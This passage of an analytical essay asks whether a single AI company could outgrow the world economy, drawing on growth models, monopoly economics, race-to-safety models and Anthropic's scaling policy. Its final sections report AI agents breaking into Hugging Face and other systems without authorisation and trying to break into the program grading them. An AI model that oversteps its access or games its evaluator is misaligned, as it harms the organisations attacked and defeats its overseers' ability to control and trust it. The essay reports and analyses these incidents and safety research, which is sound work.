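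However, Binder's economy grows at a constant rate because its technology does not improve, so it lacks the acceleration that makes the leader's share rise in Davidson's equation. Binder points out that a two-year head start would still give four times the production, but only between economies that start at the same size. A small company that doubled every year would never catch up with a large economy that also doubled every year.

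The first doubling would also take longer than a year, because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* measures the economy's size by its energy production. If the economy reinvests half of its output and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production takes 4.3 years to double and then 2.3 years to double again.

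A company's prospects are better in a simpler model in Part 2. Investors put a fixed share of US output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13 per cent, the sector matches the existing economy in about five years. If they invest only 0.1 per cent, or roughly $30 billion a year, it does so in about twelve years. A leading AI company could probably raise that much, but it would need to be the only one able to automate. If others put 13 per cent of output into the same technology from the start, their automated sector would remain 130 times as large as the company's.

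*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates how much faster growth could be if producers adapted existing methods to cheap robot labour. Companies could do without offices, build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and revive old methods that use more labour and less equipment. Binder's central estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months. At that rate, the company in Davidson's race would still need to hold its monopoly for about three to nine years to outgrow the world economy.

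Construction delays make monthly doubling much harder. In the simplest model in Part 3, capital grows at a rate *g* that satisfies:

*g* = *r* × e^(−*gτ*)

Here *r* is how much new capital each unit of existing capital makes in a year, and *τ* is the delay before the new capital starts work. Monthly doubling means a *g* of about 8.3. With no delay, machines would have to make 8.3 times their own value every year, about ten times the Part 1 figure for today's methods with equipment running day and night. With a three-month delay, the existing stock doubles three times before the new machines start work, so machines would have to make eight times as much, or about 67 times their own value every year.

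Part 1 estimates an average delay of two to three months for buildings, even if robots put up a factory in three to six months. AI could shorten the planning, but concrete still has to set, and a new chip factory needs time to make its production lines reliable. A company would need radically different machines to double its capital every month. One reader of Part 3 estimated a doubling time of about five weeks by assuming every machine was shrunk to a fifth of its normal size, since many industrial processes run faster at small scale. The reader called this a much cruder analysis.

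Readers of Part 1 raised chips as another possible limit, because the supply chain is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, so producers could expand that part early. He said he had not investigated the question in detail. A chip shortage could matter more to a company whose whole advantage is AI than chips' share of total capital suggests.

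### Why many economists expect slower growth

Explosive growth usually means growth of more than 30 per cent a year, enough to double output in a little over two and a half years. Many economists doubt that AI will bring growth close to that rate soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, completed in February 2026, of 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of about 2.5 per cent a year. The experts expected only around 4 per cent even if AI came to surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks.

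The main argument for slow growth extends to the whole economy the bottlenecks that already limit AI's contribution to research and software. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Suppose half of all tasks go to machines and half stay with people, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Total output is then:

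1 / (0.5/*a* + 0.5/*b*)

where *a* is the machines' output and *b* the people's, and both start at 1. Even if the machines' output becomes unlimited, total output only doubles while the people's stays at 1.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to American economic history and used it to project future growth. Growth eventually rises to at least 5 per cent a year, but output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 per cent higher by 2060. Growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task and slows again if people always keep a few, but the two projections look almost the same for the first 75 years.

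The exact figures deserve little weight. Jones and Tonetti describe the January version as very preliminary and say its main weakness is that they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines have taken over. In that version, the productivity of machines had risen at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of people. By March, they had lowered this estimate to 3 points. The bottleneck argument does not depend on these estimates. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. On this view, AI could cause major changes while its effect on total growth stays fairly modest for a couple of decades (Conversable Economist, *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, 2026).

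Faster economic growth would not help a company much either. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent annual growth by 2040. The post itself forecasts at least 30 per cent, on the grounds that automation will come sooner. If a company's capital grew at 13 per cent a year, Davidson's race would take 49 years even if the rest of the economy did not grow. At 30 per cent, it would take 23 years. To grow much faster than the economy around it, the company would need some reason for its factories to multiply faster than everyone else's.

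Binder argues that to forecast slow growth is to forecast that full automation will not happen, which is a claim more about technology than economics. This is largely right about his disagreement with Jones and Tonetti, since their model also allows growth to explode once no bottlenecks remain. Binder also argues that workers can move to the tasks that are bottlenecks. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers.

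That helps a company less than it helps an economy. By the same reasoning, a company that had built as much capital as the whole world has today would need about a twentieth of today's workers, unless it had automated the last tasks by then. It would have to hire them away from other employers in many countries, whose governments would see it overtaking everyone else.

Some economists are not confident that growth will stay slow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and tentatively finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. One of the main uncertainties is how strictly governments would regulate AI.

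Binder expects regulation to delay an industrial explosion but not stop it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than those that refused. In Forethought's podcast interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, he discusses why output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. But the competition between countries that protects growth does not protect any particular company, because a government could welcome automated factories and still refuse to let one company own most of them.

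## Whether rivals, suppliers and customers would take the gains

A company that wanted to own most of the world's factories would have to pay for them, and it could create enormous value but keep too little of it to afford them. How much a seller keeps depends on its advantage over the customer's next-best option.

Suppose a task is worth $100 to a customer and costs the leading AI company $10 to do, which leaves $90 for the two to share. If nobody else can do the task, the company can charge just under $100 and keep nearly all of the $90. If a rival can do the same work for $30, the leader has to charge slightly less than $30, because the rival could undercut any higher price and still make money.

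| Customer's next-best option | Leader's highest price | Leader keeps about | Customer keeps about |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $90 | $0 |
| A worker who costs $60 | $60 | $50 | $40 |
| A rival AI that costs $30 to run | $30 | $20 | $70 |
| An equally good rival AI | $10 | $0 | $90 |

Even a sole developer competes with human workers as long as they can do the job. A rival with worse AI also limits what the leader can charge. If the rival's AI costs $10 to run but does a job worth only $80, the rival can offer the customer a gain of up to $70. The leader has to match that offer, so it keeps about $20.

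Progress that everyone shares can reduce the leader's profit. If the leader's cost per task falls from $10 to $5 and the rival's falls from $30 to $15, the leader is still three times as efficient, but the gap between their costs, which it keeps as profit, shrinks from $20 to $10. It then has to sell twice as much to earn the same amount.

A monopolist would also keep less than shown in the table if it could not tell customers apart. Suppose the task costs $10 to provide, and half the customers value it at $100 and half at $40. A price of $100 would earn a profit of $90 from half the customers, or $45 per customer on average, while a price of $40 would earn $30 from each. The company would choose the higher price and keep $45 of the $60 available per customer. The customers who value the task at $40 would go without it, even though they value it at four times its cost.

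### How close prices are to costs

In late 2024 the AI market was close to the last row of the table. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found the leading models so alike that users would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55 per cent of the time. Meta, which entered the market late, gave its models away. Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Economists call this Bertrand competition, in which sellers of the same product undercut one another until the price equals the cost of supplying one more unit.

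Prices kept falling after that. At launch, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for o3 and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. But by the first half of 2026, Anthropic was taking in far more than it spent on computing. It had some pricing power, although its other costs left almost no profit to reinvest.

### Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Railways are the usual example, because a second track between the same towns costs about as much as the first and may carry no extra passengers. Frontier AI has a similar cost structure. A developer must pay for training before it sells anything, and can then serve each customer cheaply.

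Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training could eventually concentrate the market. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's 2023 model Gemini Ultra cost $130 million, and that spending on frontier training was growing about threefold a year. At that rate, training a frontier model would cost roughly $350 billion by 2030, which few companies could afford. They expect the growth to slow before training takes up too much of the economy.

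The same model can also edit text, check code and give health advice, so a company that has paid for training can enter another industry at the much lower cost of adapting it. Large companies may also have an advantage in chips, data and staff. The biggest technology firms hold private data that others cannot get, and researchers prefer employers with enough chips for ambitious work. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of the study, adds that AI developers have growing incentives to combine with chip and data suppliers and with makers of consumer products.

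Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that a large fixed cost keeps rivals out only if it is large compared with the market. They say that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion, that running ChatGPT costs about $5 billion, and that OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue for 2025. On those figures, one developer could serve the market for $6 billion and two could share it for $7 billion. The second developer would raise the total cost by only about 17 per cent, and the revenue would still cover it.

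But the $1 billion is speculative and leaves out the experiments and other training that took up an estimated 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If the full cost of development were $10 billion, one developer would spend $15 billion and two would spend $25 billion between them. The case against natural monopoly is much weaker if every competitor has to repeat all that research.

Goldstein and Salib argue that competitors do not have to repeat the leader's spending on training. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, the best model of 2023, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training a better one, V3, for just over $5 million in late 2024.

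This explains cheap competition after two or three years better than after six months, the lag Goldstein and Salib give for fast followers. Costs that halve every eight months fall by only about 40 per cent in six months. Over the 21 months between the releases of GPT-4 and V3, they would fall about sixfold rather than twentyfold. DeepSeek's figure also excludes the cost of earlier research. A company a few months behind must therefore spend a good deal, unless it can copy the leader's methods or sell something slightly worse.

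A follower can save a lot of money by selling a slightly worse model, because performance improves slowly as developers add compute. But a small difference in quality can matter a great deal in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes 100 steps without an error about 37 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent a step, that falls to about 13 per cent. The follower's model may therefore be a close substitute for the leader's in answering a customer's email but a poor one in running a month-long engineering project.

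Legal scholars who fear monopoly also point to a loop in which a better model attracts more users, whose data improve it further. Goldstein and Salib think this loop has become unimportant. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a simulated environment and learns from the attempts that succeed. This method depends more on good problems and simulations than on having many users. Training heavily on users' approval can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when GPT-4o began to flatter people.

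They allow that data from real work might become important for jobs that are hard to simulate, such as an electrician's. That is a large exception for a company that hopes to run factories. The feedback loop between use and improvement in Sytsma's model could be strong in physical work even if it is weak in mathematics and programming.

Customers prefer different models for different purposes, which makes it harder for one developer to serve everyone. These preferences help several companies survive, but also let each one charge more than its costs.

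When Korinek and Vipra first described the market in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead. A little over a year later, 16 laboratories had produced better models than the original GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra do not claim that a monopoly already exists. The continued growth in the number of developers near the top supports Goldstein and Salib's argument, but that argument depends on discoveries spreading, because costs must fall for followers as well as for the leader. If one company's AI made most of the discoveries and the company kept them secret, it could gain a monopoly through research even though the industry's cost structure did not favour one.

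### How much profit innovation needs

A developer that could never charge more than its running costs would have no commercial reason to train a new model. Goldstein and Salib therefore argue that some market power is useful, and patent law rests on the same point. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work suggests that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to keep improving but not so much that they cannot profit from their improvements.

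If a model costs $1 billion to develop and rivals match it after six months, the developer has to earn about $167 million a month above its running costs to recover that cost before they catch up. If rivals take only four months, it has to earn $250 million a month. Goldstein and Salib think the current market may be near the right balance, with about four leaders earning temporary profits that followers soon compete away. For that reason, they would not regulate prices or quality, even if the industry turned out to be a natural monopoly.

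This balance could fail if development costs kept rising and followers kept catching up faster. Only a company with a large income from another business, or with government funding, could then afford to stay at the frontier, so severe competition would lead to concentration rather than prevent it.

Goldstein and Salib also describe a future in which AI companies are huge but not very profitable. World output reaches $672 trillion in 2045, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profits to 1 per cent of revenue, so each earns $100 billion a year. The rest goes to their suppliers and customers, unless a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain captures it. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, but it shows that revenue is a poor guide to whether a company could outgrow the world. Davidson's imaginary company starts with $1 trillion of physical capital.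 One of these AI companies would need ten years of profits to buy that much, but with a 50 per cent margin on the same revenue it would need only about ten weeks.

### Investors and suppliers

Some critics of the single-developer scenario argue that AGI will come from an ecosystem of companies instead of one laboratory. Even a laboratory with a clear lead needs investors to pay for growth, suppliers to provide chips and data centres, and other firms to turn its models into useful products. Each can ask for a share of the profits or a say in decisions. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft's support helped him return within days. A laboratory that builds its own data centres to escape one powerful partner still needs others to finance and equip them.

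These critics also doubt that a laboratory could sell AI workers for close to human salaries. The forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write, include monthly prices of $2,000 for an AI office worker, $10,000 for a software engineer and $20,000 for a researcher. With rivals less than a year behind, customers would pay the leader only for the extra value of having the best model. To earn the same revenue at lower prices, a laboratory would also have to use more of its chips to serve customers, leaving fewer for research.

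Events since then support only part of this argument. Anthropic's need for outside money and its enormous computing contracts confirm that a leader depends on partners. But selling AI has been easier than the critics expected, and Anthropic and OpenAI are each approaching $100 billion a year in revenue. Partners also might not want to restrain the leader, because an investor with a large stake in it would gain more from a monopoly than from a competitive market.

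Suppliers can limit the leader's profits even if they have no say in its decisions. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, while its customers competed fiercely. Christiano has suggested that investors will anticipate AGI and predict its value fairly well. They would then bid up the price of chips and researchers until a powerful model returned perhaps three times its cost instead of 30 times. Much of the gain would go to people who already owned the chips or had the skills.

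Discussing his essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson gives the example of the chip-equipment maker ASML. A leading AI company could combine its AI with ASML's knowledge to make much better machines, but ASML could refuse the AI company's terms, wait six months and work with the second-best AI developer.

ASML's share of the gains depends on how much that alternative is worth. Suppose the two companies could earn $100 billion together, the leader could earn $20 billion without ASML, and ASML could earn $40 billion by waiting. Cooperating would earn them $40 billion more than they could earn separately. If they split that extra $40 billion equally, the leader gets $40 billion in total and ASML gets $60 billion. If the leader could keep its monopoly for years, waiting would be worth nothing to ASML, and an equal split of the extra earnings would give the leader $60 billion and ASML $40 billion.

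Kokotajlo replied that the leader could steal ASML's data, buy the company, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for the leader instead. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because companies like ASML keep their secrets in people's heads and on computers without an internet connection. He also thought that going to the suppliers would take the leader many months, because ASML built its factories from many years' worth of their output. That delay would matter greatly because the company's lead may last less than a year.

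### Whether one company could run everything

Even without powerful suppliers, companies usually stop growing long before they run a whole economy. Large firms spread their fixed costs over more sales, but their staff are harder to coordinate. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might need to agree on something, and 1,000 employees form almost 500,000. Managers have to check that people are working in the company's interest, and employees may hide mistakes or compete for promotion.

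Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that AI could remove most of these costs. If every worker were an AI that shared the chief executive's aims, managers could get honest information just by asking for it. The company would have little need for monitoring or incentives, and it could keep growing until it controlled much more of the economy than any firm does now.

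Dai adds that such a company could gain by merging monopolies in different industries. Imagine 100 customers who value a product at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $100. One monopolist makes an essential part for $10, and another uses it to make the product at no further cost. If each sets its price to maximise its own profit, the part sells for $55 and the product for $77.50, and only about 22 customers buy it. A merged company would charge $55 for the product and sell to 45 customers. Its profit would be a third higher than the separate firms' combined profit, and customers would also be better off.

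The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah told Dai he doubted that shared aims would remove every limit on a company's size. In his experience of large companies, he shared the company's aims but its plan was too large and complicated to understand easily. He added that copies of an AI would have different information and might have different skills. Dai answered that the company could run each division almost as a separate firm, with a chief executive who intervened only when coordination brought a clear gain. Shah replied that a division with no outside competitor might become inefficient, and no one would have a better alternative.

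Shah came to agree that conflicting aims probably burden firms more than communication does, though Dai remained somewhat uncertain. Neither had measurements of how well large groups of AIs coordinate. Dai's argument also depends on AI reliably pursuing the chief executive's aims, which developers cannot yet guarantee.

If the argument is right, very large firms become more plausible, but the AI developer would not necessarily be one of them. A car maker or a bank that rented enough reliable AI workers could also expand with less bureaucracy. The developer gains an advantage only if it refuses to rent out its best workers or charges enough to capture most of the savings. Dai himself thought that countries might put all their productive resources under one AI. Shah thought governments were more likely than companies to centralise like this, because laws already limit corporate power.

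### How technology leaks out

A company can keep control of its AI and still lose its advantage through diffusion, the spread of its technology to others. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph showing that the model performed better with more time to think. Forethought argues that the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also hire a leader's staff, steal its files, train their models on its AI's answers, or take apart the chips and robots it sells.

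The spread of the technology can destroy the leader's profits without passing them to a rival. If a rival stole the leader's model and could run it just as cheaply, competition between them could drive the price of the $100 task down to $10. The leader would lose its $90 profit, the thief would gain almost nothing, and customers would save $90. A commercial thief therefore has less reason to steal the model than a government that wants it for its own use.

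Davidson expects trade to spread the technology even if nobody steals it. Most factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so the most profitable use of American AI would often be abroad. He imagines AI systems telling workers in Germany how to use existing factories to build robots. Engineers in Germany could study these robots, which could also build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for this work, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains, but a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains itself.

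A single company could also keep its know-how from spreading more easily than a country could. Suppose one sale abroad earns an American firm $10 million but teaches foreign competitors enough to cost American firms as a whole $50 million in later sales. If the seller bears only $5 million of that loss, it will make the sale unless the government stops it. A company that controlled the whole industry would bear the full $50 million and refuse. It could also tell its AI not to help customers copy its products, though customers might then prefer a slightly worse AI without that restriction.

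### Whether copying can keep up

In the comments on Davidson's essay, Kokotajlo extended his argument about leaks and spying to reverse engineering. All three would continue at human speed even if the leader's research became 100 times faster, so the leader might not need to stop its technology from spreading. By the time German engineers understood a new robot, for example, the leader would have replaced it many times over. AI would also leave spies with fewer people to recruit, because hardly anyone would know the important secrets.

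Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too. He saw no reason why AI should speed up copying less than inventing, since copying starts with more clues. Kokotajlo agreed that copying could be nearly as fast if both sides had equally good AI, but he was describing a leader whose rivals had worse AI. Davidson then estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He accepted that copying might be too slow to matter while such a gap lasted.

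Davidson thought the rapid improvements in software would eventually run out, and rivals would then get equally good AI. If building factories and robots took many more years, they would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the industrial expansion to begin before the software improvements ended, so the leader might already have more than half of the useful physical capital when its rivals caught up.

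Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the frontier. The estimate leaves out models that developers keep in-house, and rivals that download a model still need the chips to run millions of copies. Still, a leader that sells its best model can currently expect free alternatives to roughly match it within months.

The effect on profits depends on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose the cost of doing the $100 task halves every eight months and a rival is four months behind. When the leader's cost is $10, the rival's is about $14, so the leader can keep only about $4. If the leader's progress became ten times faster while copying still took four months, the rival would be five halvings behind and its cost would be $320. The rival could not do the task at a profit, so only the cost of human workers would limit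 the leader's price. If AI also made copying ten times faster, the lag would fall to about 12 days and the leader would again keep about $4.

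## Using the lead to make AI safer

A developer months ahead of its rivals can use part of its lead to make its AI safer instead of using it all to increase sales. It can delay its next model while its staff look for faults, and still release first. It can also use its AI systems for alignment research. The hopeful version of the single-developer scenario depends on the company doing both, and it assumes that the company can control the AI it is using.

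The length of the lead limits how long the company can pause or slow down. If it is three months ahead, it can stop for three months before a rival catches up, or work at half speed for six.

### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled how careful the leader of a race to build powerful AI can be without losing. In their model, *n* teams compete to finish first. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

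Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, a team does not mind which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, enmity is 0.5, and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could overtake it by going just below 0.4. Winning that way would be worth about 0.4 to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so it would overtake. If the leader chose 0.4 instead, the runner-up would have to go below 0.2 to win, and letting the leader win would also be worth 0.2. It would have no reason to try, so the leader can settle at 0.4. In general:

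leader's safety level = lead over the runner-up / enmity

The level cannot exceed 1, so a lead as large as the enmity is enough for complete safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know less. If they do not even know their own capability, all of them choose *µ*/(*en*). If each knows only its own, it chooses its capability divided by (*en* − *e* + 1). Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

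| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. In this example, the average lead is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *µ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five.

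Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the average danger is always lowest when no team knows where it or its rivals stand, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to take risks. But a leader that is far ahead benefits from knowing it. With five teams and an enmity of 1, every team chooses a safety level of 0.4 if none knows where anyone stands. If they all know, the leader can choose a higher level whenever its lead is above 0.4, which happens in about a third of races.

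The model therefore supports the claim that a company with a long lead can take more precautions and still win. It is weaker evidence that a company would use its whole lead for safety, because a team in the model gains nothing by winning sooner. A real company that releases its AI three months earlier gets three more months of revenue, so it might give up some precautions to release sooner. The race in the model also ends when the first AI is built, whereas in reality a careless rival could finish second and cause the disaster that the leader had avoided.

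### Pause commitments and the size of the lead

Anthropic's own rules make a similar link between having a lead and being cautious. Under the company's original commitment, quoted by PC Gamer, its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. That commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February replaced it. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now promises to delay development or release in two situations.

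Anthropic has promised to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In February it took "highly capable" to mean, roughly, able to fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until it can match them.

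Anthropic has not promised to delay if it is in a close race against careless rivals. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves it free to decide either way.

Given today's leads, the first promise may never apply. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies, and clear evidence is hard to get because rivals have unreleased models. Anthropic can also change or drop the promise. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose changes, which the board approves after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company.

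Williams and Freund call the February version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy its most significant update yet in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that many now expected only safety work that would not much interfere with its business plans. Their complaint matters if one company controls transformative AI, because a company that dropped one promise under competitive pressure could drop another when it was far ahead and had more to gain.

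### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training within months of that change, although neither had a long lead. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and that stricter security caused significant costs and delays to its research. The new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covered. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the industry needed shared safety standards, but that OpenAI acted without waiting for them.

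Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it improved its monitoring and security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams stopped developing new features. Gizmodo dates the first staff moves to early April, so the summer's incidents cannot have prompted all of them. Most of the training had resumed by the start of September, according to OODA Loop.

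These pauses are evidence that companies in a close race will sometimes slow down. OpenAI paused for two weeks, more than a quarter of the seven weeks that a developer has typically stayed in first place on Epoch's index. But each company paused only part of its work, and only after its AI had broken into other organisations' computers. Each company had to worry about lawsuits, regulators and customers as well as catastrophic risk. The pauses probably overlapped, so perhaps neither company lost much ground to the other.

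No developer has yet had the kind of lead described in Anthropic's policy, so nobody knows whether a company would use one to make AI safer. The summer's events are especially weak evidence of what a company would do if it were a year ahead and faced a danger that had not yet harmed anyone.

### Asking everyone to slow down

In September Anthropic's chief executive asked for a much longer delay than either company had taken. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers most need to study. But now, he wrote, an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

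A year or two is four to eight times as long as a three-month lead, so a leader could not get that much time by slowing down alone, at least while its rivals stay as close as they are today.

Amodei therefore asked for coordination. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He proposed slowing development first through common standards and limits on the rate of progress among developers in democratic countries, then by seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. He also wanted to keep China from getting advanced chips so that it could not overtake the United States in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

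Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race he wanted to slow. If every developer slowed equally, the leader would stay first, but its lead in capability would shrink, as it does whenever progress slows. A joint slowdown would therefore keep Anthropic ahead but reduce what it could do with its lead.

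Rivals' support for the plan was also weaker than it sounded. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but later said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but developers would keep building more powerful systems just as fast. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

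Even companies willing to pause might hesitate to agree to do so together, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. An article in Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, argues that uncertainty about what the law allows already discourages developers from working together on safety. It quotes a leading developer as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. If every developer waits for the others, there may be no pause, but a sole developer would have no rivals to wait for or reach an agreement with.

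### Putting AI to work on alignment

A company can make more progress on safety in each month of its lead if AI does some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known faults, including deception, power seeking, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and answering disguised harmful requests. The study comes largely from Anthropic, which also makes the AI that did the research.

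For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open-weight model to show less of it. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, described it in a short paper, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it for the other agents to build on. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

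The score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues combined the scores from the three to five tests for each fault with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that improve results on every test. With two tests, closing 40 per cent of the gap on one and 10 per cent on the other gives 20 per cent overall, but closing 40 per cent on one and none on the other gives zero. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The scoring program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

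The agents reduced all ten faults but did not eliminate them. In each case, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents knew nothing about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In some runs on caving in to users, however, the full system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to propose methods for the same tests. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents did no better or worse when they started from a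 researcher's idea.

In another experiment, closer to what a leading developer might do, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. However, the early version had already received some alignment-related training, and the audit covered only faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

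A company does not have to dominate the economy to afford this kind of research. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips for training. Rivals can also repeat the work, because Chen and colleagues published their code.

The agents need a good test for each fault, and nobody can write one for an undiscovered fault. Some dangerous behaviour may also appear only when an AI works by itself for days, so each experiment on it would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment research could therefore speed up less than capabilities research, where it is easier to tell whether a change has worked.

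Suppose AI does 80 per cent of safety research ten times as fast, while the other 20 per cent still needs people and takes as long as before. Safety research then goes about 3.6 times as fast overall, so a three-month lead is enough for almost 11 months of work at the old pace. But if AI also makes capability research ten times as fast, the company's models advance in those three months by as much as they would have in 30 months at the old pace. The company would still have to slow its work on capabilities to let safety research catch up.

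### Whether the company controls its AI

Real developers can only estimate how safe their AI is, unlike teams in the race model, which choose their safety level and know what it is. In 2026, the leading developers' estimates were sometimes badly wrong.

In the Hugging Face incident, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them, as Amodei describes. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company learned on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. This was a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If a developer does not know what its AI is doing, extra months before release help only if it spends them finding out.

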